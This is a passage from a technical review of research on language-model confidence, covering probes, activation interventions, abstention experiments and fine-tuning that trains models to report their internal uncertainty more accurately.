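| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |

In the first row, Qwen3-8B learned to judge its own answers better from eight models' records than from its own record alone. In the last row, the general predictor was trained without any answers from Phi-3-mini but did better than a predictor trained on that model. The general predictor also judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own P(True).

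Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence is a skill that one model can learn from many models' records, and that it doesn't depend on introspection. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor, which could explain much of its lead. They also fine-tuned whole models and did not probe the original activations, so they may have missed a small amount of inside information.

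Srey and colleagues passed one model's finished claims through a second model and used probes to read the second model's activations. They think the results suggest that a probe can be useful without access to the model that wrote the text.

### A model's own activations against another model's

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states provide any extra information once an outside source has the same advantages. They used three models of similar size: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The outside sources for each model were the other two and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for purposes such as search. Three question sets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. The main probes were linear and read the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

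On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's own activations did slightly better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success. Gemma's lead might therefore have come from richer activations in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations indicate that it will recall an answer, Llama will usually recall it too, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success without any information about Llama.

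Testing only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong removes this help. The team did not retrain the probes on those questions. Llama is right on them exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a probe retrained on Gemma's activations could score well by learning to predict Gemma's failures and reporting them as Llama's successes, using only information about Gemma. The probes were instead trained on the full set, where the two models usually agree, so they had no opportunity to learn this reversal.

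On these questions, the models' own activations did better than the best outside source in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by a statistically significant margin. Neural-network probes gave the same result. The models' own activations had no such advantage in mathematics, and the outside sources usually did better on a set of school word problems.

The size of the factual advantage needs care. Ashuach and colleagues give it as about 5%, using the formula

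share of gap closed = (own AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC)

So the 5% is a share of the gap between the outsider's score and a perfect score. The advantage in AUC is about 0.02. When the team later added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another outside source, the nine advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven remained statistically significant.

The same formula shows how low the scores were. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, averaged over all the layers tested. At the best layer, the nine scores for the models' own activations work out to roughly 0.53 to 0.59. A score in that range does little to help decide whether to trust an answer. Some decline is expected, because models disagree mostly on questions near the limits of what they know, where success is hard to predict.

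Part of the gap between the probes could come from errors by the probe on Gemma's activations, not from information in Llama's own. If that probe relies on signs of Gemma's success, it will wrongly predict Llama's success on questions that only Gemma gets right. But these errors could arise only if Gemma's activations contained something specific to Gemma. If both models' activations held only the visible difficulty of the question, neither probe should do better. The possibility of such errors therefore makes it less clear which model has privileged information, but most of the case that such information exists still stands.

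Ashuach and colleagues argue against another explanation, that disagreement questions are unusual in ways that make all probes perform worse. They say this should lower the scores of both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes' scores fell more.

The pattern across layers supports the idea that the advantage comes from memory. In the early layers, a model's own activations were no better than another model's. The advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there, which is consistent with a model gradually retrieving a fact. Memory could also explain why mathematics is different. Two models of similar ability can store different facts, partly because their training text differs, but the difficulty of a maths problem lies more in the problem itself, so another model can detect it.

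Even on factual questions, much of what the probes detect is familiarity with names and topics. The team replaced each question with "This text discusses..." and a list of its names and nouns, then ran the model on that. On the full test sets, the probes kept 54–75% of their advantage over guessing for the three factual sets. They fell to chance on the school word problems, since a list of nouns such as "savings account" gives almost no information about the calculation. Familiarity could be common to many models or particular to one, so this test does not show how much of it is privileged.

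Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models' P(IK) scores also suggests a small model-specific effect. Both experiments used factual questions and showed a difference that neither the question nor the other model's record could fully explain.

Neither experiment used the last token of the answer itself, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found also comes from probes that had an answer to judge. Ashuach and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that a model has a small amount of privileged information before it answers a factual question, but leaves open whether it has more after writing the answer.

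## Intervening on activations: how stated confidence is produced and what drives behaviour

A signal can be specific to one model and still have no effect on what that model does. Since a probe's success cannot show that the model uses what the probe detects, researchers test for use by changing the activations. Besides steering, they have three main methods:

- Ablation replaces an activation with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was particular to this one.
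- Patching corrupts part of the input, then restores a single original activation to see how much of the normal output returns.
- Swapping replaces an activation with one taken from a different question.

Steering and patching test whether changing activations at one point is enough to shift the output. Ablation tests whether the output depends on what was removed, and swapping helps identify what kind of information an activation contains.

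### An assessment stored before the request

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used all four methods on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

They compared two hypotheses about when Gemma computes its confidence. It might do so only at the end of the prompt, when it has to write a rating. Or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in its activations and retrieve it later.

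The layout of the prompt makes it possible to tell these apart, because a line break separates the answer from the request for a rating that follows. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request. If they still carry a confidence signal that the rating depends on, Gemma must have computed that signal before the request.

| Method | Line break after the answer | Next token | Colon just before the rating |
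|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Ratings moved up or down, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Ratings moved, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Rating partly restored, best at layer 25 | No effect | Rating almost fully restored, after layer 30 |
| Ablation | Rating partly disrupted, most at layer 25 | No effect | Rating partly disrupted, after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Ratings shifted towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Same shift, at later layers |

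In the patching experiment, the team replaced the answer's tokens with averages to remove Gemma's information about the answer. Its rating fell to the lowest label. Putting back the original activation at the line break, in one layer, partly restored the rating.

The swaps are the best evidence that the line break holds information about confidence and not just about the answer's content. When the team replaced the line-break activation in a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, although the prompt's question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no such shift.

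Changing the activations at the next token had no effect on the rating (see the "next token" column), even though probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence from that token. Decoding information from activations is therefore not enough to show that they influence the rating.

The team also traced how information reaches the rating by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the colon to the question or answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. So at the colon, the model seems to retrieve an earlier assessment instead of making a new one. But most digits did not change, and blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect in the original, longer prompt,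 possibly because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage as the main route to a rating, but not the only one.

The prompt is an imperfect test of what Gemma does unasked because it opens by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier. Gemma assessed the answer before it was asked for a rating, but that opening may have encouraged it to do so. The team argues that the activations are the same as when Gemma first writes the answer, which is true only if the preceding text is also the same.

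### What the stored state contains

The simplest account of stated confidence is that it restates token probability, so a model states high confidence in an answer it was likely to write. Neuroscientists call this a first-order account because one signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a partly separate process assesses the choice after the system has made it.

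The evidence from Gemma favours the second kind. Steering, patching and ablating activations at the last token before the answer, where Gemma selects the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues infer that the stored state is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate, and stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than average token probability did (0.75). The additional 38% could include anything about the question or answer that changes the rating, even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

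A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the same state helps Gemma detect its mistakes. The researchers showed Gemma its trivia answers, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, as expected, since its own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible.

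Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break had an AUROC of 0.958 for predicting which ones Gemma would reject, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and other outputs. This shows that Gemma's verdict was largely settled before anyone asked for it. When Gemma accepted a wrong answer, the state at the line break usually indicated acceptance too. The paper takes the result as evidence that the model has more information about its own accuracy than it communicates, which goes too far because every answer in this comparison was wrong and the probe was predicting Gemma's verdict.

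The second answers are better evidence of unreported information. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor its token probabilities predicted which replacements would succeed. The line-break probe did so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 cases. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the best output-based measure. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the model could do better that its output did not reveal.

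This study's interventions also illustrate why a null result is hard to interpret. Restoring the line-break activation after corrupting the answer recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, yet ablating that activation alone had no effect. Ablating it together with the last token of the answer did more damage at some layers than ablating the last token alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping information.

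### Deciding whether to answer

Confidence could affect a model's ratings without affecting anything else it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether it also affects the decision to answer a question or abstain. The questions were 1,000 obscure factual ones, each with four options, and the experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose an option. The researchers recorded the token probability of that option, rescaled to improve its calibration, and separately asked for a confidence label.
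2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its rescaled token probability from the first phase, C, predicted when it would abstain. The fitted rule is approximately

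chance of abstaining = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. The rule therefore predicts that the model abstains on 73% of questions when its confidence is 57%, and on 27% when its confidence is 97%.

Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. But it left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 would be a perfect fit). The prompt had falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so some abstentions may reflect suspicion that no option was correct rather than uncertainty about the answer.

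Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that might produce it, attributed 67% of the change in abstention to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma used confidence to decide whether to abstain.

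These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting cases according to the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The vector is therefore partly a direction for abstaining, so it is unsurprising that it changes how often Gemma abstains. The mediation analysis has a similar problem, because its measure of confidence is close to being the outcome itself. The measure includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable.

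The fourth phase does not depend on a steering vector. The researchers told the models to answer if their confidence was above a given threshold. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it still abstained half the time. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

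In the same study, probes trained on Gemma's activations at the last token before it chose an option explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in rescaled token probability. Each result held largely independently of the other, so both measures seem to reflect only part of a larger internal state.

That state contained little information about whether Gemma would answer correctly. The probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. After the researchers controlled for the two confidence measures, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention no better than chance, at 0.51. They conclude that Gemma abstains because of its confidence, not because it has privileged access to whether it is right. However, the probe detected so little correctness signal that there was little left to test, and Orgad and colleagues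 found their strongest correctness signals in the answer itself, which Gemma had not yet written at that point.

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although it predicted correctness less well than token probability did.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

If stated confidence predicts decisions better than it predicts correctness, it may not be an estimate of correctness. Dharshan Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this. A model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later, it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The rating comes before any mention of that decision.

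Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, the rating's AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. In reasoning models, the rating's AUROC was also higher for the decision in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

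Probes on the token immediately after the answer showed a much larger difference. The table gives AUROCs for two Gemma models on the multiple-choice factual questions.

| Prediction | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Correctness, from token probability | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Correctness, from a probe | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Later decision, from all confidence measures together | 0.65 | about 0.82 |
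| Later decision, from a probe | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both probes read activations that the model computed before the prompt about the decision. In Gemma 4, a probe on the last token of the question scored only 0.68 for predicting the decision. Most of the signal therefore appeared once the model had an answer.

A difference between the two AUROCs does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model's rating is a rough estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the rating is below 50%, the rating will predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

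Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

The test does not rule out the simpler explanation. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right on the evidence, but a model rates one at 80% and the other at 40%, and stands by any answer it rates above 50%. Subtracting 60 from each rating leaves +20 and −20. These remainders perfectly predict the two decisions but carry no information about correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. Yet both ratings were estimates of correctness, and the remainders are simply the errors in them. According to the paper, such errors should not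 predict the decision, but that follows only if they affect the rating and not the decision.

A further result bears on whether readiness to commit is a separate state. When Kumaran projected Gemma 4's activations onto the decision probe's direction, they formed two clusters whose sizes closely matched the shares of answers that the model later gave and withheld. That looks more like a choice already made than a graded estimate. But the probe's direction was chosen to separate those two groups, so projecting onto it tends to push them apart.

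Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, and pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect. This shows that a direction specific to stated confidence can influence whether the model abstains, but not whether that direction represents commitment or a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

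### Evidence from other teams and models

The four studies above come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind, which also develops the Gemma models. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) at the University of Virginia provide independent causal evidence on a narrower point in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers.

For each wrong answer given with high confidence, the researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with the correct one, changing nothing else. Confidence rose in some cases and fell in others. They focused on the cases where it fell sharply, meaning the model had rated its wrong answer much higher than the correct one. In two models with 3 billion parameters, a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised the confidence rating at the last token of the prompt. Cutting the 3,000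 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

Intervening on the ten most important components also improved calibration. On questions about obscure facts, steering reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and ablation reduced Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.570 to 0.018. A lower ECE doesn't show that the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time would get an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16 by stating 20% for every answer, and Llama's Brier score after ablation was 0.161.

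Zhao and colleagues studied the position where the model writes its rating. Their results agree with the DeepMind finding that later layers at the end of the prompt turn an internal signal into a rating, and with Miao and Ungar's success in steering stated confidence. They did not study the position just after the answer or test whether the model stored the signal earlier, so the evidence for storage still comes mainly from one group.

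| Study | Models with altered activations | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, on stored confidence | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | Trivia; also maths and MMLU for Gemma |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on detecting errors | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Trivia |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Gemma 3 27B | Multiple-choice facts |
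| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Gemma 4 31B | Multiple-choice facts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Short factual questions, MMLU |

The work on decisions also studied larger models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash, but only their outputs. Magistral is the only model in the table that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Ablating only the line break had little effect on it, apparently because its written reasoning also carried confidence information.

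The link between stated confidence and decisions does not always hold. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models often passed on questions despite stating high confidence, though their confidence ratings varied too little to predict much.

### Misreading one signal or reporting another

Together, the experiments suggest that Gemma assesses its answer once it has one, and that its rating and verdict depend partly on this assessment. They also suggest that its later decision to stand by the answer closely follows the assessment, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

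The results on timing appear to conflict. Changing activations before the answer had no effect on the rating in the trivia experiments, but activations before the answer predicted the rating fairly well in the abstention study. This is probably because the abstention study listed the four options in the prompt, so Gemma could assess them before choosing. Probes found almost nothing at the end of the question, before the options appeared.

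This account complicates the popular claim that models know they are wrong and fail to say so. In the Sydney example, the model's 95% and the probe's 30% could differ for either of two reasons:

1. The rating is an attempt to report how likely the answer is to be right, and it misreads a signal that contains better information. This is what Miao and Ungar mean by a failure of readout.
2. The rating accurately reports a different state, in which the model is ready to stand by "Sydney". The probe's 30% comes from other information that plays little or no part in the rating.

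Only the first fits the popular claim well. In the second, the report matches the state that produced it, and the problem is that this state is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. This is true whether the state is a readiness to commit to an answer or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

For Gemma, the causal evidence favours the second possibility. When researchers change the stored assessment, Gemma's ratings change to match. When Gemma accepts a wrong answer, the assessment usually also represents that answer as right. These experiments provide no evidence that Gemma presents an answer to the user as right while the state that guides its behaviour represents it as wrong.

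Gemma 4's stated confidence leaves out some information about correctness. Its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the probe. Token probability also reached 0.66, so on these questions the probe added nothing about correctness beyond the model's output probabilities. Stated confidence may leave out more on other tasks. On maths, Orgad and colleagues' probes clearly beat token probability, and Gemma's activations held a weak sign of which mistakes it could correct.

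A more direct test would be to steer the model along the direction that a correctness probe finds. If the rating changed, the model would be using that signal, perhaps too weakly. If neither the rating nor the decision changed, that would suggest the model was not using the signal, at least in the form that the probe detects. Kumaran's steering experiments all used directions defined by confidence, so they do not answer this question.

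## Can models be made to report the signal?

Developers can change how a model states its confidence by fine-tuning it. They train the model on many questions, each paired with an answer and a target confidence figure, adjusting its weights until it writes similar figures itself. Most of the studies below use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

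The target for a model's stated confidence can come from a probe, from repeated sampling or from whether the answer was right. More accurate stated confidence helps users whatever its source, but it is evidence about what the model can report about its own state only if the model uses an internal signal to produce it.

### What a model could report before it answers

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* measured how much of the internal uncertainty signal is missing from the stated confidence of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered nine sets of questions in three domains. Each model stated its chance of success before and after answering, and linear probes read its activations at both points.

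The study then used distillation, which trains one predictor to imitate another. The teacher was the probe on activations from after the answer. The student was trained to reproduce the teacher's scores using only activations from before the answer. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Domain | Stated, before | Probe, before | Student, before | Stated, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
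| Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The student did better than a probe trained on right and wrong labels at the same point, probably because a teacher's score of 0.6 or 0.9 is more informative than the label "right". The student was also better calibrated. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.161 for the early probe and 0.104 for the late one.

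The paper calls the method sample-efficient because a student with 25 training examples beat an early probe with 25 labels, though the teacher had already learned from about 1,000 marked answers. With 500 examples, the student also beat the early probe on new question sets from the same domain, in all five models. The method brought no consistent benefit when the domain changed, for example from facts to mathematics.

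The student is a separate classifier, so it doesn't change the confidence the model states. The simplest way to improve that stated confidence is to ask for it after the model has worked on the problem instead of before. With this change, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic.

### Training a model to state its success rate

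Cacioli tried to change the stated confidence itself in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that nearly always stated the maximum. Cacioli publicly registered the method and the criteria for failure before the experiment. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

The registered version dropped the 893 questions on which Gemma's most frequent answer was wrong, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the low confidence targets, and the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the registered rules.

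Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated at 95% and on 22.3% of those it rated at 5%. A control copy, trained on the same targets shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so practice at writing confidence figures does not explain the gain. The result needs replication because Cacioli devised this version after seeing the first one fail and ran it once, on one model.

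Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-sample signal, with an AUROC of 0.999, into a single written figure. The 0.999 is a misleading benchmark because it comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires the answer key, and a model that gets a question right ten times will almost certainly get it right again. A fairer comparison is the best probe on the untrained model, which reached 0.837. Even by that standard, the trained report left out some of the signal.

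Accuracy on trivia stayed 7.5 percentage points below its original level. Wrong answers in the training data can't fully explain this, since the registered version excluded those questions and lost just as much accuracy. On MMLU, which the training had not included, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and Cacioli suggests the training may have changed the format of the answers in a way that suits multiple-choice tests. The shuffled copy provides little evidence on this because only 66 of its 498 responses contained a gradable answer.

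A success rate also treats different kinds of failure alike. A model that names ten different wrong authors and a model that names the same wrong author ten times both score zero. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built a target called CogConf that combines the success rate with how much the wrong answers differ in meaning and how often the model declines to answer. Their training method, CogAlign, fine-tunes stated confidence towards this target. They report better calibration on six sets of factual questions, some from outside the training domain, with no loss of accuracy.

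### Training a model to state a probe's score

Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), is the most direct attempt to make a model report a probe's reading. A linear probe scored each of the model's answers, and fine-tuning taught the model to state that score as its confidence. The study tested eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, school word problems and school science questions.

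Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95–99%, while probes on seven of the eight had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, in models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probes' discrimination. Averaged over six training runs per model, the AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. The improvement carried over to two other factual question sets, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA.

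Larger models were harder to train. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the score came from the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence figures rather than from the figure it wrote. That score had an AUROC of 0.797. On word problems, the same kind of score reached 0.862, which was higher than the AUROC of the probe that had supplied the targets.

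Cacioli interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which the information exists but does not reach the position where the model writes its confidence. Activation patching supports part of this interpretation. Patching activations at that position transferred 91% of the effect in one direction and 89% in the other, while patching in the middle of the question had no effect. 83% of answers stayed the same. The training therefore seems to act where the model produces the rating. But activations there reflect everything the model has computed so far, including any new estimate it has learned to make from the question and answer.

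A recovery of more than 100% also counts against the idea that the model only reports the signal the probe detects. Either the probe missed some of the information in the activations, or the fine-tuned model learned to assess answers in ways the original could not.

### Training on correctness alone

Some methods improve stated confidence without measuring any internal signal. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: the best strategy is to state the true probability. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q,

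expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

A model's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 95% gives an expected score of 0.63, and stating 30% gives 0.21. Bani-Harouni et al. (*Rewarding Doubt*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to express calibrated confidence as part of their answers. They found that calibration also improved on tasks outside the training, and they suggest that the models had developed a general awareness of their confidence.

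The result does not fully support that conclusion. A scoring rule penalises inaccurate confidence figures regardless of how the model produces them. A model could lower its penalty by using an internal sign of doubt, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

### A new route or a new estimate

The same ambiguity affects every training result above. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the model in the Sydney example still answers "Sydney" but states 40% confidence. Training may have taught the model to base its stated confidence on an internal signal of doubt that it already had. Or it may have taught the model to state lower confidence on questions about capitals when a country's largest city is more famous than its capital. The new figure reflects something that was already in the model only if the first explanation is right.

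Shuffled targets cannot separate these explanations because both require targets that match the questions. A better control is to train two models on model A's graded answers, with A learning to predict its own success and model B learning to predict A's success. If B does as well as A, then A's improvement can be explained without access to its own state. The experiment should also be run with B as the subject, since otherwise A might predict better just because it is the more capable predictor.

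Even this control has a weakness, which Ashuach and colleagues encountered in their probe comparison. B's own uncertainty may help it predict A's mistakes, so a tie could occur even if both models were reading internal signals. Testing on questions that only one of them gets right reduces the problem.

Xiao and colleagues came close to running this control on confidence, but the models were too close to the accuracy of always guessing the same answer to show whether either had an advantage in predicting itself.

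### How settled an answer is

Another way to tell the explanations apart is to test models on unfamiliar topics. An estimate learned from particular kinds of question should fail there, while one based on an internal signal should still work. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model, together with a linear readout, to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the right option. The test questions came from topics left out of the training.

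Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the readout's correlation was 0.73. (The readout is a number from a trained head, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), so part of the change may come from no longer asking for words.)

The team then asked what the readout was tracking. They compared the probability of the right option with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

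consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% option is wrong, the right one has a probability of only 1%.

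On medical questions, the readout from Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with the probability of the right option. The readout was far too high on questions where the model firmly preferred a wrong answer, and it never fell below 25%, the score for blind guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the readout correlated more strongly with the probability of the right option (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, the readout went back to tracking consistency.

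So training gave the readout a general signal of how settled the model's answer was, which appeared early and carried over to new subjects. It also taught the model how often it was right on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer might learn this. Yax and colleagues call these first-person and third-person metacognition.

This result makes it less likely that training will expose confident mistakes in general. A model that reliably chooses "Sydney" has a settled answer, so the signal that transfers would indicate high confidence despite the mistake. The result also fits the evidence from Gemma that stated confidence tracks readiness to stand by an answer more than correctness. But the "first-person" label is an inference, because the team did not check whether a second model could learn to predict how concentrated the first model's answers were.

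*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides better evidence that training can connect a model's internal uncertainty to its stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B did two tasks. In one, it stated its confidence in a multiple-choice answer. In the other, the Delegate Game, it chose whether to answer a question or hand it over. Fine-tuning used only the choices from the game, but it also brought stated confidence closer to the model's uncertainty over the answer options, which the study measured separately. After training, the activations from which the model reported its confidence contained more information about that uncertainty. Changing activations along the relevant directions changed the reports while mostly preserving accuracy.

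Practice at writing confidence figures can't easily explain these results, since the game involved none. As in Yax and colleagues' work, though, the reported signal was uncertainty over the options, which can be low even when the answer is wrong.

The wording of a self-report may also encourage models to guess how certain they "should" be from how hard a question looks. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) introduced the Delegate Game to discourage such guessing. After controlling for these surface cues, the paper found that most models' choices in the game were more closely related to the entropy of their answers than their confidence ratings were. Some of the signal may therefore affect models' decisions without affecting the confidence they state.

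### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Research on introspection used the two-model control before research on confidence did. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to short prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would favour a short-term option. They then trained other models on the same response data. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's responses. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

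Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model's knowledge of grammar is reflected in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, which should be higher for "the keys are here" than for "the keys is here". They asked 21 open models to judge sentences and compared the answers with those probabilities. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to report on themselves, so the two results are compatible. A model may need training before it can use whatever introspective access it has.

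Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether models can explain their own behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and tests their causes by editing the prompt. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b.

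The researchers turned such experiments into yes–no questions about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves, and trained separate versions on an equal number about the other model. Training helped, but each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. All four trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation.

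Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes–no judgement with an explanation. A separate predictor model then guessed how the first model would judge a similar profile, with and without the explanation. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

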